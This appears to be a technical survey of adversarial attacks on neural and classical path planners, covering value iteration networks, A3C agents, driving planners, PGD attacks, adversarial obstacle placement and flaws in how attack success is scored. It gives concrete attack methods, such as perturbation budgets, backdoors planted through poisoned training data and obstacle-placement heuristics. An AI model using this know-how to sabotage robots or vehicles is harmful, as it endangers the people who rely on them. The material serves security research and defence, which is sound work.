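# Adversarial Attacks on Neural Path Planners and Gradient-Based Defences

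## How neural path planners work and where they can be attacked

Path planning is the task of finding a route from a start to a goal without hitting anything. Delivery robots, robot arms, self-driving cars and video-game characters all need it. Classical planners compute the route with a search algorithm that a programmer specified in full. A neural path planner uses a trained network for some or all of this work. The network can guide the search to a good route faster, or let the planner work from camera images in which nobody has marked the obstacles.

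A small, well-chosen change to the input can make a trained neural network give a badly wrong answer, as researchers first showed for image classifiers in 2013. An attacker who changes a neural path planner's map, camera picture or training data may leave a robot short of its goal, send it on a long detour or steer it to a place the attacker chose. Which of these outcomes is possible depends a good deal on what part of the planning the network does.

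### The planning problem and two classical ways to solve it

Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, state the problem in a form general enough for most planners. A planner $f$ receives a map $\mathcal{M}$, a start $s_0$ and a goal $g$, and returns a trajectory $\tau = [s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T]$ that solves

$$\min\; c(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau = f(\mathcal{M}, s_0, g),\;\; \tau(T) = g,\;\; s_t \in \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{M}) \text{ for all } t,\;\; \text{length}(\tau) \le L.$$

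Here $c$ is a cost, usually the length of the path, $\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{M})$ is the part of the map free of obstacles, and $L$ is the maximum path length. A path that stays inside $\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{M})$ is feasible. On a grid, a step into a free cell commonly has a cost of 1, and a step into an obstacle has infinite cost.

A* search, from 1968, solves the grid version and finds a route whenever one exists. For each cell $v$, it adds $g(v)$, the cost of the best path found so far from the start to $v$, to $h(v)$, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, often the straight-line distance. The algorithm keeps an open list of candidate cells. It selects the candidate with the smallest sum, moves it to a closed list, adds its neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it selects the goal. It then traces the route backwards from the goal, going from each cell to the one that led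 to it.

Rapidly-exploring random trees (RRT) suit continuous spaces, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, where a fine grid would have too many cells. The algorithm draws a random point, finds the nearest node of a tree rooted at the start, and grows a short branch towards the point. It keeps the branch if it hits no obstacles. When a branch ends close enough to the goal, the route is the path through the tree from the start to the end of that branch. A variant, RRT*, also reconnects nodes when doing so shortens their path from the start.

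### Networks inside a search

The least invasive way to use a network is to keep the search algorithm and change only its costs. *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues, 2020) trains a convolutional network to turn a map, with the start and goal marked, into a guidance map that gives each cell a non-negative cost. A\* then minimises the sum of these learned costs instead of the true distance. If the network has learned to recognise dead ends, it can assign them high costs so that the search doesn't waste time there.

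Training such a network requires passing derivatives back through the search, but picking the single best cell from a list has no useful derivative. Yonetani and colleagues therefore pick a single cell in the forward pass and treat the choice as a smooth weighting of the candidates in the backward pass. *Contrastive Diffusion Guidance for Spatial Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that the last step, tracing the route back, stays non-differentiable, so derivatives reach only the record of which cells the search visited. Those derivatives are enough for training and would be enough for an attacker too, so a classical algorithm inside a planner does not by itself block gradients.

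On a map with marked obstacles, Neural A* checks every step against those obstacles whatever the network outputs, so it still finds a route if there is one. Bad guidance from the network can only make the route longer or the search slower. A raw photograph has no marked obstacles, so the learned costs alone determine which ground counts as passable.

In RRT, the corresponding learned component is a neural sampler. *A Survey on the Integration of Machine Learning with Sampling-based Motion Planning* (2022) describes the general method, which is to train a network on solved problems and then use it to speed up planning on new but similar ones. In *Motion Planning Networks* (2018), one network compresses the obstacles into a short code, and another predicts the robot's next position from that code, the current position and the goal. Because a neural network comes with no guarantee, the same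 paper combines it with RRT*. A follow-up, *Motion Planning Networks* (2019), uses the network to propose points for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to uniform random sampling. In its test environments, this was at least 30 times faster than plain RRT*. The return to random sampling also happens to be a safeguard, because a corrupted sampler would waste the early rounds but the tree would then spread everywhere as usual.

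However, such guarantees assume unlimited time. Xiong and Jagannathan study a version of RRT with a neural sampler and a version of A* with a learned heuristic $h$. Both stop after a set number of samples or steps and return the path to the last state reached. That state may not be the goal, so an attacker who controls the network's suggestions can control where the path ends.

### Networks that compute values

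Another family of planners works out how good it is to be at each place on the map, and then moves towards better places. The mathematics comes from Markov decision processes, which describe a problem by its states (here, cells), the actions open to the agent, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$. The value $V(s)$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect from $s$, with each later step counting for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Value iteration computes it by repeating one update over all states:

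$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big].$$

For example, an agent on a three-by-three grid starts at the left end of the middle row, with the goal at the right end, and can move up, down, left or right. The goal's value is fixed at 1, every other cell starts at 0, moves earn no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each update then sets every cell except the goal to 0.9 times the highest value among its neighbours. After one round, the three cells next to the goal hold 0.9. After two, the start holds 0.81. After three, the two left-hand corners hold 0.729, and the values stop changing. At the start, the agent compares the cell on its right (0.9) with those above and below (0.729 each) and goes straight across to the goal in two moves.

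Each entry below gives the value on the open grid, then the value from the same calculation with a wall in the centre cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.729 / 0.729 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Middle row | 0.81 / 0.656 (start) | 0.9 / wall | 1 / 1 (goal) |
| Bottom row | 0.729 / 0.729 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

Apart from the wall, only the start has a new value. Its shortest route now takes four moves, round the top or the bottom, so its value is $0.9^4$, or about 0.656. Value also now takes four rounds to reach the start. If the calculation stopped after two, both free cells next to the start would still hold 0, and an agent at the start would have no reason to choose one over the other.

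Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that each round of this procedure can be written as standard neural-network operations. Summing over neighbouring cells with fixed weights is a convolution, and choosing the best action is a maximum over the convolution's output channels. Their value iteration network, or VIN, stacks $K$ such rounds, with $K$ proportional to the grid size. The network learns from examples both a reward map, which ideally gives the goal a high reward and obstacles a low one, and the convolution weights that stand in for the transition probabilities. A final layer converts the scores at the agent's cell into an action.

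A trained VIN only approximates value iteration. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto et al., 2018) tested VINs on 15 by 15 mazes with four directions of movement. With the smallest filters, the predicted path had the optimal length from 55.6% of states at 5 rounds, 93.4% at 20 and 71.2% at 30. The drop at 30 fits the paper's broader finding that VINs train unstably. The best VIN reached the goal from 94.1% of states, compared with 99.5% for the paper's own design, which replaces the maximum with a gated recurrent update. Because a VIN misses some goals even without an attack, any measured attack rate has to be compared with that baseline.

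A VIN treats every move as possible everywhere and relies on low rewards to keep the agent out of obstacles. If the network in the small grid had learned a value of 0.75 for the wall, the agent at the start would drive into it, because 0.75 is higher than 0.729. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states, one or more colliding moves scored at least as high as some valid move. This is an upper bound on the collision rate, because the agent takes only its top-scoring move. Their alternative, CALVIN, learns separately which moves are available and cuts the figure to 1.6%. They also saw VIN agents stop at false peaks, where the learned value was higher than at any neighbouring position but the goal was elsewhere.

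### Agents that learn from local observations

The earliest attack work on path finding, from 2018, targets a different kind of system, a reinforcement-learning agent trained with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). As *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) describes it, A3C trains one network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each action, and the value estimates future reward. Several copies of the agent act in parallel and update shared weights. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the loss for each output. The policy loss makes an action more likely when its result was better than the value output predicted, and the value loss is the squared error of that prediction.

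In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) trained agents of this kind on grid maps from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100 cells. At each position, the agent learns whether there is an obstacle, which directions are open and whether it has reached the goal, but it never receives the whole map. The agent's value map is a surface drawn over the grid, with its height at each position given by the agent's value output there. In the paper's plotted example, the surface is lowest near the start and the obstacles and highest near the goal.

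A VIN recomputes its values from whatever map it receives. The A3C agents learned theirs on the clean map and then had to find their way on a changed one, so away from the new obstacle the value map still describes the old layout. The small grid shows why this could hurt. Let an agent keep the open-grid values after the wall goes up. It cannot go right, so it moves up to the corner. From there the next cell along the top row is worth 0.81, and so is the start that it has just left. Going back looks exactly as good as going on. (A real A3C agent acts on its policy output and does not compare values directly, so this is a sketch of the mechanism and no more.)

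### Driving planners

Planners for self-driving cars start from camera images and have no grid to search. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) examined four recent ones and found the same steps in each. An encoder turns the images into a bird's-eye-view feature map. The planner takes a fixed set of candidate trajectories, which in three of the four is a vocabulary of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 entries. One or more learned heads score every candidate, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

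None of the four planners runs a separate geometric or kinematic check after scoring. Three are called vocabulary retrieval planners, and the fourth is called a diffusion planner because it generates outputs by removing noise in steps. This distinction matters less to an attacker than the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe candidates. Two of the planners include scoring heads for collisions and for leaving the road, but these heads are networks that read the same camera features, so an attack on those features also affects them.

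### Three things called "the gradient"

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes, and in which direction the change is steepest. Papers on this subject use "gradient" for three different pairs of quantities without specifying which. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong a network with weights $\theta$ is when it receives input $x$ and the correct answer is $y$.

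Training uses the weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, to adjust the weights so that the error falls, while the input stays fixed.

The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is computed with the weights fixed and gives the direction in which changing the map or image would increase the error fastest. Most gradient attacks change the input in that direction.

The position gradient, $\nabla_p V(p)$, describes how the learned value changes with the agent's position $p$ when the weights and map are fixed. On the open 3-by-3 grid, a step right from the start raises the value by 0.09 and a step up lowers it by 0.081. This gradient does not measure the effect of adding a wall, because that would change the input map.

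Chen and colleagues use "gradient" in two of these senses in one paper. The "gradient band" in their title is a strip of the map along which the value rises fastest, so it comes from the position gradient. "Gradient regularization", which they list among the defences to compare with their own, is a penalty on the input gradient. The comparison is therefore between defences that use different gradients.

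### What attackers can reach and what they know

An attacker with access to the surroundings can change the map by placing objects in them. Chen and colleagues argue that the invisible pixel noise used against image classifiers would not work on their agents, because these detect obstacles and open directions rather than pixels. They instead add visible, baffle-like walls that leave a way round, and call the result a dominant adversarial example. The plainer term "adversarial map" covers any map deliberately changed so that the planner fails although a good route still exists.

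If a planner takes camera images as input, an attacker can manipulate those images. Bouzidi and colleagues consider one attacker who intercepts the camera feed and alters its pixels, and another who sticks a printed patch on a nearby vehicle.

An attacker can compromise a planner through its training data, long before the robot moves. Xiong and Jagannathan point out that many robotics datasets now accept contributions from anyone, and people publish trained models on sites such as Hugging Face without an audit. Someone who poisons the data, or trains a model and gives it away, can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern appears on the map.

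Attackers also differ in how much they know about the network. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks on trajectory planners this way. The white-box attacks it lists use gradients to alter vehicle trajectories or the map context, while the black-box attacks rely on repeated queries, a substitute model or reinforcement learning. A substitute model works because adversarial inputs transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data. The distinction hardly matters for a planner whose weights are public, since anyone can download them and mount a white-box attack. Bouzidi and colleagues deliberately assume white-box access, as the strongest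 case that a defender should plan for.

### The basic attack and two basic defences

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took a gradient attack and a defence that other researchers had already introduced and wrote them as two halves of one optimisation problem. Start by fixing a set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes that the attacker may make, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, then repeats

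$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big( x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back inside the allowed set. Against driving planners, Bouzidi and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range and take 20 steps of 2/255, so a pixel pushed in the same direction every time reaches its limit after four steps. They also replace $L$ with a loss that needs no correct answer and directly rewards unsafe motion. The planner's final choice of trajectory blocks the gradient, so they replace that choice with a weighted average of all the candidates while computing the attack.

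Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. It looks for weights that do well on the worst allowed version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting inputs performs the outer minimisation. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against their strongest white-box attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Against attacks transferred from other networks, accuracy was above 95% on the digits and 64% on CIFAR-10.

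Input-gradient regularisation tries for a similar result without generating any attacks. The idea dates from 1992, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it as a defence. With $H(y,\hat{y})$ for the usual classification loss between the correct answer $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$, training minimises

$$H(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_x H(y,\hat{y}) \rVert_2^2 .$$

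The added term penalises the network when its loss changes steeply with the input. If small changes to the input barely change the loss, they should do little harm, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on clean data the designer will risk for that. On three sets of digit and letter images, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks trained this way strongly resisted adversarial examples transferred from other networks, often more than adversarially trained networks did when the changes were large. They also report that the regularised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks".

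These results are for image classifiers and need care when applied to planners. Adversarial training gives assurance only against the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. Adding a wall to a grid map flips a few cells from free to blocked, with no value in between, rather than changing many pixels slightly. To protect against adversarial maps, $\mathcal{S}$ would have to include such walls. The gradient penalty is even less suited to these changes, because it flattens the loss close to the training inputs, and a map with a new wall is far from them. Neither method appears among the trajectory-planning defences that Li and colleagues catalogue. Those defences restrict the agent's actions during training, learn safety constraints from expert demonstrations, or check a planned trajectory for danger before the vehicle follows it.

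## When a changed map counts as a successful attack

An added obstacle can lengthen a robot's journey in two ways. It may block the shortest route, so that every planner has to take a longer one, or it may leave a good route open that a particular planner fails to take. Only the second case exposes a weakness in the planner, but the two cases look the same in a test that records just late or missing arrivals.

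Both can happen on the three-by-three grid used earlier, where a wall in the centre raises the shortest route from two moves to four. An agent that takes four moves has made no mistake, even though its path is twice as long as before. An agent that goes up to the corner, steps back to the start and then goes round takes six moves, two of which result from its own error.

### Solving the changed map exactly

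To separate the two effects, a tester can solve the changed map with an exact planner, one that always finds a shortest route if any route exists. On a grid where every move counts as one step, breadth-first search is enough. It visits cells in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. A\* gives the same guarantee as long as its estimate $h$ of the remaining distance never exceeds the true value.

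Let $c^*(\mathcal{M})$ be the cost of the best route on the original map and $c^*(\mathcal{M}')$ the cost of the best route on the changed one, and let $c_f$ be the cost of the route that planner $f$ takes. The increase in the planner's cost then splits into two parts:

$$c_f(\mathcal{M}') - c_f(\mathcal{M}) = \underbrace{c^*(\mathcal{M}') - c^*(\mathcal{M})}_{\text{harder map}} + \underbrace{\big[c_f(\mathcal{M}') - c^*(\mathcal{M}')\big] - \big[c_f(\mathcal{M}) - c^*(\mathcal{M})\big]}_{\text{fooled planner}}.$$

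If the wandering agent took the direct route on the open grid, the wall added four moves to its path, two because the map is harder and two because of the agent's own mistakes. When the neural planner never reaches the goal, there is no path length to compare, so the exact planner is used only to check whether a route exists. If one does, the neural planner has failed outright. Otherwise, the obstacle has sealed off the goal, and the map is not adversarial because no planner could have done better.

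The last bracket in the formula removes the errors that the planner already made on the original map. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examined every failure of a neural maze solver over six runs of 1,000 ordinary mazes. Of 33 wrong answers, 31 were paths that reached the goal but were longer than necessary, most by two steps. Only one didn't reach the goal. A tester who checked only whether the path reached the goal would have missed nearly all of these errors.

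Some benchmarks already include the necessary checks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tests how well models solve mazes from pictures, builds its solvable mazes wall by wall and confirms after each addition that the goal is still reachable. It then uses breadth-first search to list the shortest routes, up to 50 per maze. Researchers who test attacks on grid maps could do the same with very little computation.

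### Obstacle attacks on planners without a network

A\* is a useful contrast to neural planners because it has no network to attack. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to delay a robot rather than stop it, since a late robot attracts less suspicion than a stuck one. Their attacker knows the map, the robot's position and its goal, and can use malicious software or intercepted messages to add a false obstacle to the cost map, the grid of costs that A\* uses to plan a path.

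The attack finds the best place for that obstacle by brute force. It runs A\* once to get the original route, then reruns it with the obstacle at each step of that route in turn, and keeps the position that gives the longest new route. The obstacle has to be big enough to force a real diversion without blocking every route. The search runs while the robot is moving, so the robot may pass the chosen position before the obstacle appears.

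In a simulated warehouse, the robot travelled to each of 23 goals three times with the attack and three times without it. A four-legged robot then repeated the test on three small real layouts.

| Setting | Mean delay | Mean delay as a share of normal time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Real tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Real turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
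| Real T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |

The success rate is a poor measure of harm. On the layout with a turn, every attack succeeded, but the robot lost only about a quarter of a second. In the tunnel, where there were few other ways through, its travel time nearly doubled. Szvoren and colleagues consider the delay the more meaningful measure and conclude that robustness depends heavily on the surroundings as well as on the algorithm. In the formula above, the harder map accounts for the entire increase in the planned route, since the attack places its obstacle at whichever of the positions it tries gives the largest $c^*(\mathcal{M}')$.

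The obstacle existed only in the cost map, so the robot detoured around empty floor. An exact planner using the real floor would have gone straight through, but one using the corrupted cost map would have taken the same detour. A test of the robot's planner therefore needs a control that uses the map the planner received. Comparing the robot's path with one planned on the real floor measures the damage from corrupting the map.

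The opposite mismatch occurs in an attack that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, in which obstacles sit where the robot's sensors can't see them. The planner again solves the map it has, but the path that is clear on that map hits something in the room. Szvoren and colleagues cite collision rates of up to 90% for this attack.

A fair control gets the same information as the planner, at the same moment. *Adversarial Plannning* (2022) attacked D\* Lite, a relative of A\* that repairs its route when it discovers a change. The attack first used brute force on 500 random mazes of 15 by 15 cells to find the most harmful single wall in each, and stored the three-by-three pattern of cells around it. An adversary then used these patterns to place walls while the agent was on its way. One wall added 2.48 steps on average, and up to two walls added 4.62. An exact planner given the finished maze at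 the start might avoid some of those steps, because it would know which gaps were going to close, and D\* Lite did not.

An exact check is much harder for a robot arm, because the planner searches a space with one dimension per joint. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) obstructed a simulated seven-joint arm with small boxes. Their attacker knows the arm's geometry and the scene but never queries the planner.

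The attack starts by sampling 15,000 collision-free poses of the arm and dividing the space around it into 2 cm cubes. Each pose adds a weight to every cube that the arm fills. The weight is larger for poses that are well clear of obstacles and from which the arm can move freely. The attacker then places boxes with 5 cm edges one at a time, each where it covers the most weight that earlier boxes left uncovered. A box must lie in a corridor between the start and the goal region but at least 10 cm from either, so the attack can't succeed by just covering the goal.

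Tang and colleagues tested the sampling-based planners RRT, PRM\* and BKPIECE in three tabletop scenes. They ran each setting 500 times, giving the planner one five-second attempt per run. When the new attack placed five boxes, no planner found a path in any scene. Success rates were between 73.2% and 99.0% with five randomly placed boxes, and between 39.8% and 75.2% with the 2024 attack by Wu and colleagues, which queries a planner repeatedly as it searches for positions. Random placement needed between 39 and 93 boxes on average to reduce success to zero, while the new attack needed fewer than five.

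Tang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves no valid path, and they describe the five-box result as complete occlusion, but they measured failure to find a path within five seconds. A sampling-based planner can't prove that no path exists, so a longer search might have found one through a narrow gap. The boxes still made the problem harder for all three planners, as one would expect from an attack based only on the arm's geometry. In one scene, the clearance around BKPIECE's successful paths also fell by almost half as the number of boxes rose from one to three.

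The boxes also stopped two learned policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. With five boxes, their success rates dropped to zero, but so did those of the classical planners, so this result can't show that the networks were easier to fool. When the classical planners fail, they usually just report that they have found no path, whereas the learned policies often hesitated near a box, drifted into it and got stuck.

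When the attack placed three boxes, the classical planners still found a path in 22.4% to 65.0% of attempts, so some routes remained. OpenVLA never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in 14.2% of attempts. The two policies may have missed routes that a search would have found, but the gap is at most weak evidence that the attack fooled them. They also did worse than the classical planners with three randomly placed boxes, where OpenVLA succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and π0.5 in 58.4%, compared with at least 75% for the classical planners. In addition, the published figures for the policies are not broken down by scene.

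Planners that don't use neural networks can also be fooled. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020) describes trajectory optimisers that fail when a single obstacle makes their gradients ambiguous.

### Four outcomes for value iteration networks

A value iteration network (VIN) can be fooled, and it can respond to a new obstacle in several ways. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018) sorted these responses into four classes in *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*. They generated 5,000 pairs of 28 by 28 maps, each consisting of a random map and a copy with one extra obstacle. They had a VIN plan a path on both maps, with moves allowed in eight directions, and classified each pair by comparing the two paths.

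| Outcome | Rule | Pairs | Verdict on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal not reached | The two paths end in different cells | 1,632 | Success |
| Fork | Where the paths part, they are more than 4 cells apart both horizontally and vertically | 204 | Success |
| Detour | Where the paths part, they are at most 4 cells apart both horizontally and vertically | 1,076 | Failure |
| Unchanged | The two paths are identical | 2,088 | Failure |

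By this count, 1,836 of the 5,000 added obstacles (36.7%) succeeded. The 4-cell threshold is specific to this map size, and Wang and colleagues note that it should change with the grid. The rules as written also have a gap, because a pair whose paths differ by more than 4 cells in only one direction is neither a fork nor a detour.

A simple comparison of coordinates identifies the unreached and unchanged pairs. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort the rest into detours and forks because they considered a full comparison of coordinates too slow. They drew both paths on one blank 28 by 28 grid, the original in red and the new one in blue, with red on top wherever the paths coincide. A detour looks roughly like a line and a fork like an irregular polygon. Because forks were rare, the researchers added flipped and rotated copies of the fork images until the training classes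 were balanced.

A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with as wide a margin as possible, labelled 97% of the test images correctly, up from 91% without the extra copies. A convolutional network labelled 76% correctly and a simpler neural network 68%. Detours make up 1,076 of the 1,280 pairs in these two classes, so always answering "detour" would be correct for about 84% of them. Both neural networks did worse than that if the test images had the same mix. The complete method sorted 100 pairs in 0.22 seconds, while a person took about 300 seconds by eye.

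The classifier sorts paths quickly and well, but its classes don't distinguish a harder map from a fooled planner. All four rules compare the VIN's new path with its old one, not with the best route left on the changed map.

The problem is clearest in the "goal not reached" class. A map changed by adding an obstacle that seals off the goal would fall into this class, although no planner could have reached the goal. The rule also compares the endpoints of the two paths with each other, not with the goal, so it would count an attack as successful if the VIN missed the goal on the original map and reached it on the changed one.

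Forks are ambiguous for a different reason. A grid often has several equally short routes that lie far apart, especially when diagonal moves are allowed. A new obstacle may make the VIN switch to another route of the same length, or block a corridor so that the best remaining route lies far away. In both cases, the attack counts as a success even though the VIN's new route is correct.

The two "failure" classes could also include real errors. A path may stay within 4 cells of the original and still waste moves. An unchanged path may run through the new obstacle, because the rule only compares coordinates. The 36.7% therefore measures how often one extra obstacle changed the path substantially. The rate at which obstacles caused VIN errors could be higher or lower. An exact planner and a collision check would show whether the VIN made an error in each of the 5,000 pairs.

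### A score that adds seconds to cells

For their A3C agents, Chen and colleagues rate each changed map with a single number:

$$F_{\text{attack}} = \omega_1 \max(T - \varepsilon,\, 0) + \omega_2\, d(A, D).$$

$T$ is the time the agent takes, $\varepsilon$ is a threshold for normal time, and $d(A,D)$ is the straight-line distance between the agent's final position and its destination. The attack counts as successful whenever $F_{\text{attack}}$ is above zero. The weights add up to 1, and $\omega_2$ is the larger because Chen and colleagues consider failing to arrive more serious than arriving late.

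Their table of 16 example maps contains enough information to recover the weights and the threshold. Three late arrivals took 85, 94 and 109 seconds and scored 13.75, 16.00 and 19.75. The distance is zero for an agent that has arrived, so only time contributes:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{16.00 - 13.75}{94 - 85} = \frac{19.75 - 16.00}{109 - 94} = 0.25, \qquad \varepsilon = 85 - \frac{13.75}{0.25} = 30 \text{ seconds}.$$

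That leaves 0.75 for the distance weight. These values and the calculations that follow are inferred from the published table; Chen and colleagues do not state them.

With these weights, the score can rank outcomes in the opposite order to the one intended. An agent that reaches its goal after 94 seconds scores 16.00, while one that stops at (16,16) and never reaches its goal at (19,19) scores 8.18. By the paper's reasoning, the second agent did worse, yet its score is about half as large. The agent that arrives after 109 seconds also scores higher than ten of the twelve agents in the table that never arrive.

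The problem is that the score adds seconds to cells, counting three seconds of delay as much as one cell of distance. On a 20 by 20 map, the distance term cannot exceed about 20.2, the value for opposite corners, while the time term keeps growing as long as the agent wanders. Straight-line distance also ignores walls. An agent one cell from its goal but on the wrong side of a long wall looks almost successful, even if its shortest remaining route runs halfway round the map. An exact planner could supply the length of that route instead.

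The time limit is also a problem, because no single limit fits the table. The distance from (16,16) to (19,19) is about 4.24 cells and contributes 3.18 to the score of 8.18. The other 5.00 corresponds to 20 seconds above the threshold, so the run must have ended at 50 seconds. Nine of the ten non-arrivals on the first three maps fit a 50-second limit, but another agent on one of those maps arrived after 85 seconds. On the fourth map, the scores of both non-arrivals consist of distance alone, which implies a limit of 30 seconds or less, but a third run there lasted 109 seconds. Some of the agents recorded as never arriving might have arrived with more time.

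The size of the score doesn't affect the attack success rates in the paper, because any value above zero counts. The 30-second threshold does affect them, but it doesn't distinguish a confused agent from one with a long route. On the fourth map, the agent needed 8 seconds with one added obstacle and 109 with another. If the best routes on the two changed maps were about equally long, the second obstacle fooled the agent badly, but the table doesn't give those lengths.

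As a control, Chen and colleagues report that an agent using Q-learning, an older method that learns a value for every action in every position, gets round the added obstacles and reaches the goal. This rules out the simplest objection, that the obstacles in those tests blocked every route. It doesn't show how long the remaining route was. And if the Q-learning agent trained on the changed map, it had an advantage over the A3C agent, which had trained only on the clean one.

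An exact planner that sees the whole map can establish that a route exists and how long it is, but it has an advantage over the A3C agent, which senses only its immediate surroundings. A planner like D\* Lite, which starts with the clean map and discovers the new wall only on reaching it, is a better comparison for judging how well an agent with such limited senses could have done.

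## Placing obstacles where the planner's values rise fastest

An attacker who can add one obstacle to a map has hundreds of cells to choose from, many of them far from the robot's route. In 2017 and 2018, a group based mainly at Beijing Jiaotong University published four methods for choosing where to put obstacles, each against a different learned planner. Three rank single cells by how likely an obstacle there is to disturb the path. The fourth, Chen and colleagues' attack on A3C agents, computes a strip of the map and builds walls across it.

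### Ranking the cells of a map

The 2017 method targets value iteration networks (VINs). *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a survey from the same group, says that the attacker sees the whole map and the path the VIN predicts on it. The survey classes the attack as black-box because the attacker doesn't need the network's weights.

Three rules decide where the obstacle goes. An obstacle disturbs the path less the farther away it is, it works best around a turning point of the path, and it works less well close to the goal. For a free cell $y$ and a goal $g$, the rules become three scores:

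$$v_1 = \omega_1 \min_{x \in \text{path}} \lVert x - y \rVert_2, \qquad v_2 = \omega_2 \min_{t \in \text{turns}} \lVert t - y \rVert_\infty, \qquad v_3 = \omega_3 \lVert g - y \rVert_\infty .$$

The first distance is the straight-line one. The other two are the larger of the row difference and the column difference, which is the number of moves a chess king would need. Because $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ shrink exponentially with distance, $v_1$ and $v_2$ rise over the first few cells and then fall. They therefore favour cells near the path, as the rules require, although the formulas seem to reward cells far from it. The attacker combines the three scores, sorts the cells and puts obstacles on the best ones.

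Cells on the predicted path score zero, so the attack places the obstacle beside the path. The old route stays open, and if it was a shortest route before, it still is. Any extra length on the new path then comes from an error in the VIN's planning, not from a harder map.

The experiment didn't measure how much longer the path became. As Wang and colleagues point out, the attackers looked for a difference between the two paths by eye, so a switch to another equally short route could count as a success. By that standard, cells chosen by the rules did better than cells chosen at random from fixed areas, such as the area around turning points. The 36.7% success rate that Wang and colleagues later measured can't simply be read as a rate for this method, because they describe a detour as a path that goes round the added obstacle, which suggests that some of their obstacles stood on the route.

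The survey by Chen and colleagues also criticises the rules for summarising attacks that happened to work rather than following from an analysis of the VIN algorithm, and the tests for using maps no larger than 28 by 28 cells.

The next target was Q-learning, which keeps its learned values in a table, with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in position $s$. After each move, with reward $r$ and new position $s'$, the agent corrects the entry:

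$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In 2018, Xiang and colleagues tried to predict which cells would disturb such an agent if an obstacle appeared there. According to the 2019 survey, their model scores each cell by a weighted sum of four quantities: its position relative to a line running from a chosen "key point", its distance from the key point, its distance from the agent's original path, and the angle at the key point between the cell and the goal. The model then outputs the ten highest-scoring cells.

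The weights come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of quantities along which data varies most. PCA on its own does not use information about which obstacles worked. A quantity can vary widely from cell to cell and still poorly predict the outcome, so a regression on successes and failures would have been the more natural choice.

The model's precision, the share of its proposed cells that disturbed the path, reached 70% on maps of 28 by 28 cells. How good this is depends on the share of ordinary cells that would also disturb the path. For example, if half of the cells near the path would disturb it, picking nearby cells at random would give a precision of 50%.

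A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the stored table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values. In *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training*, Bai, Niu and colleagues (2018) looked for weak points directly in those values, which makes their attack white-box. They used two criteria, which the 2019 survey describes in detail.

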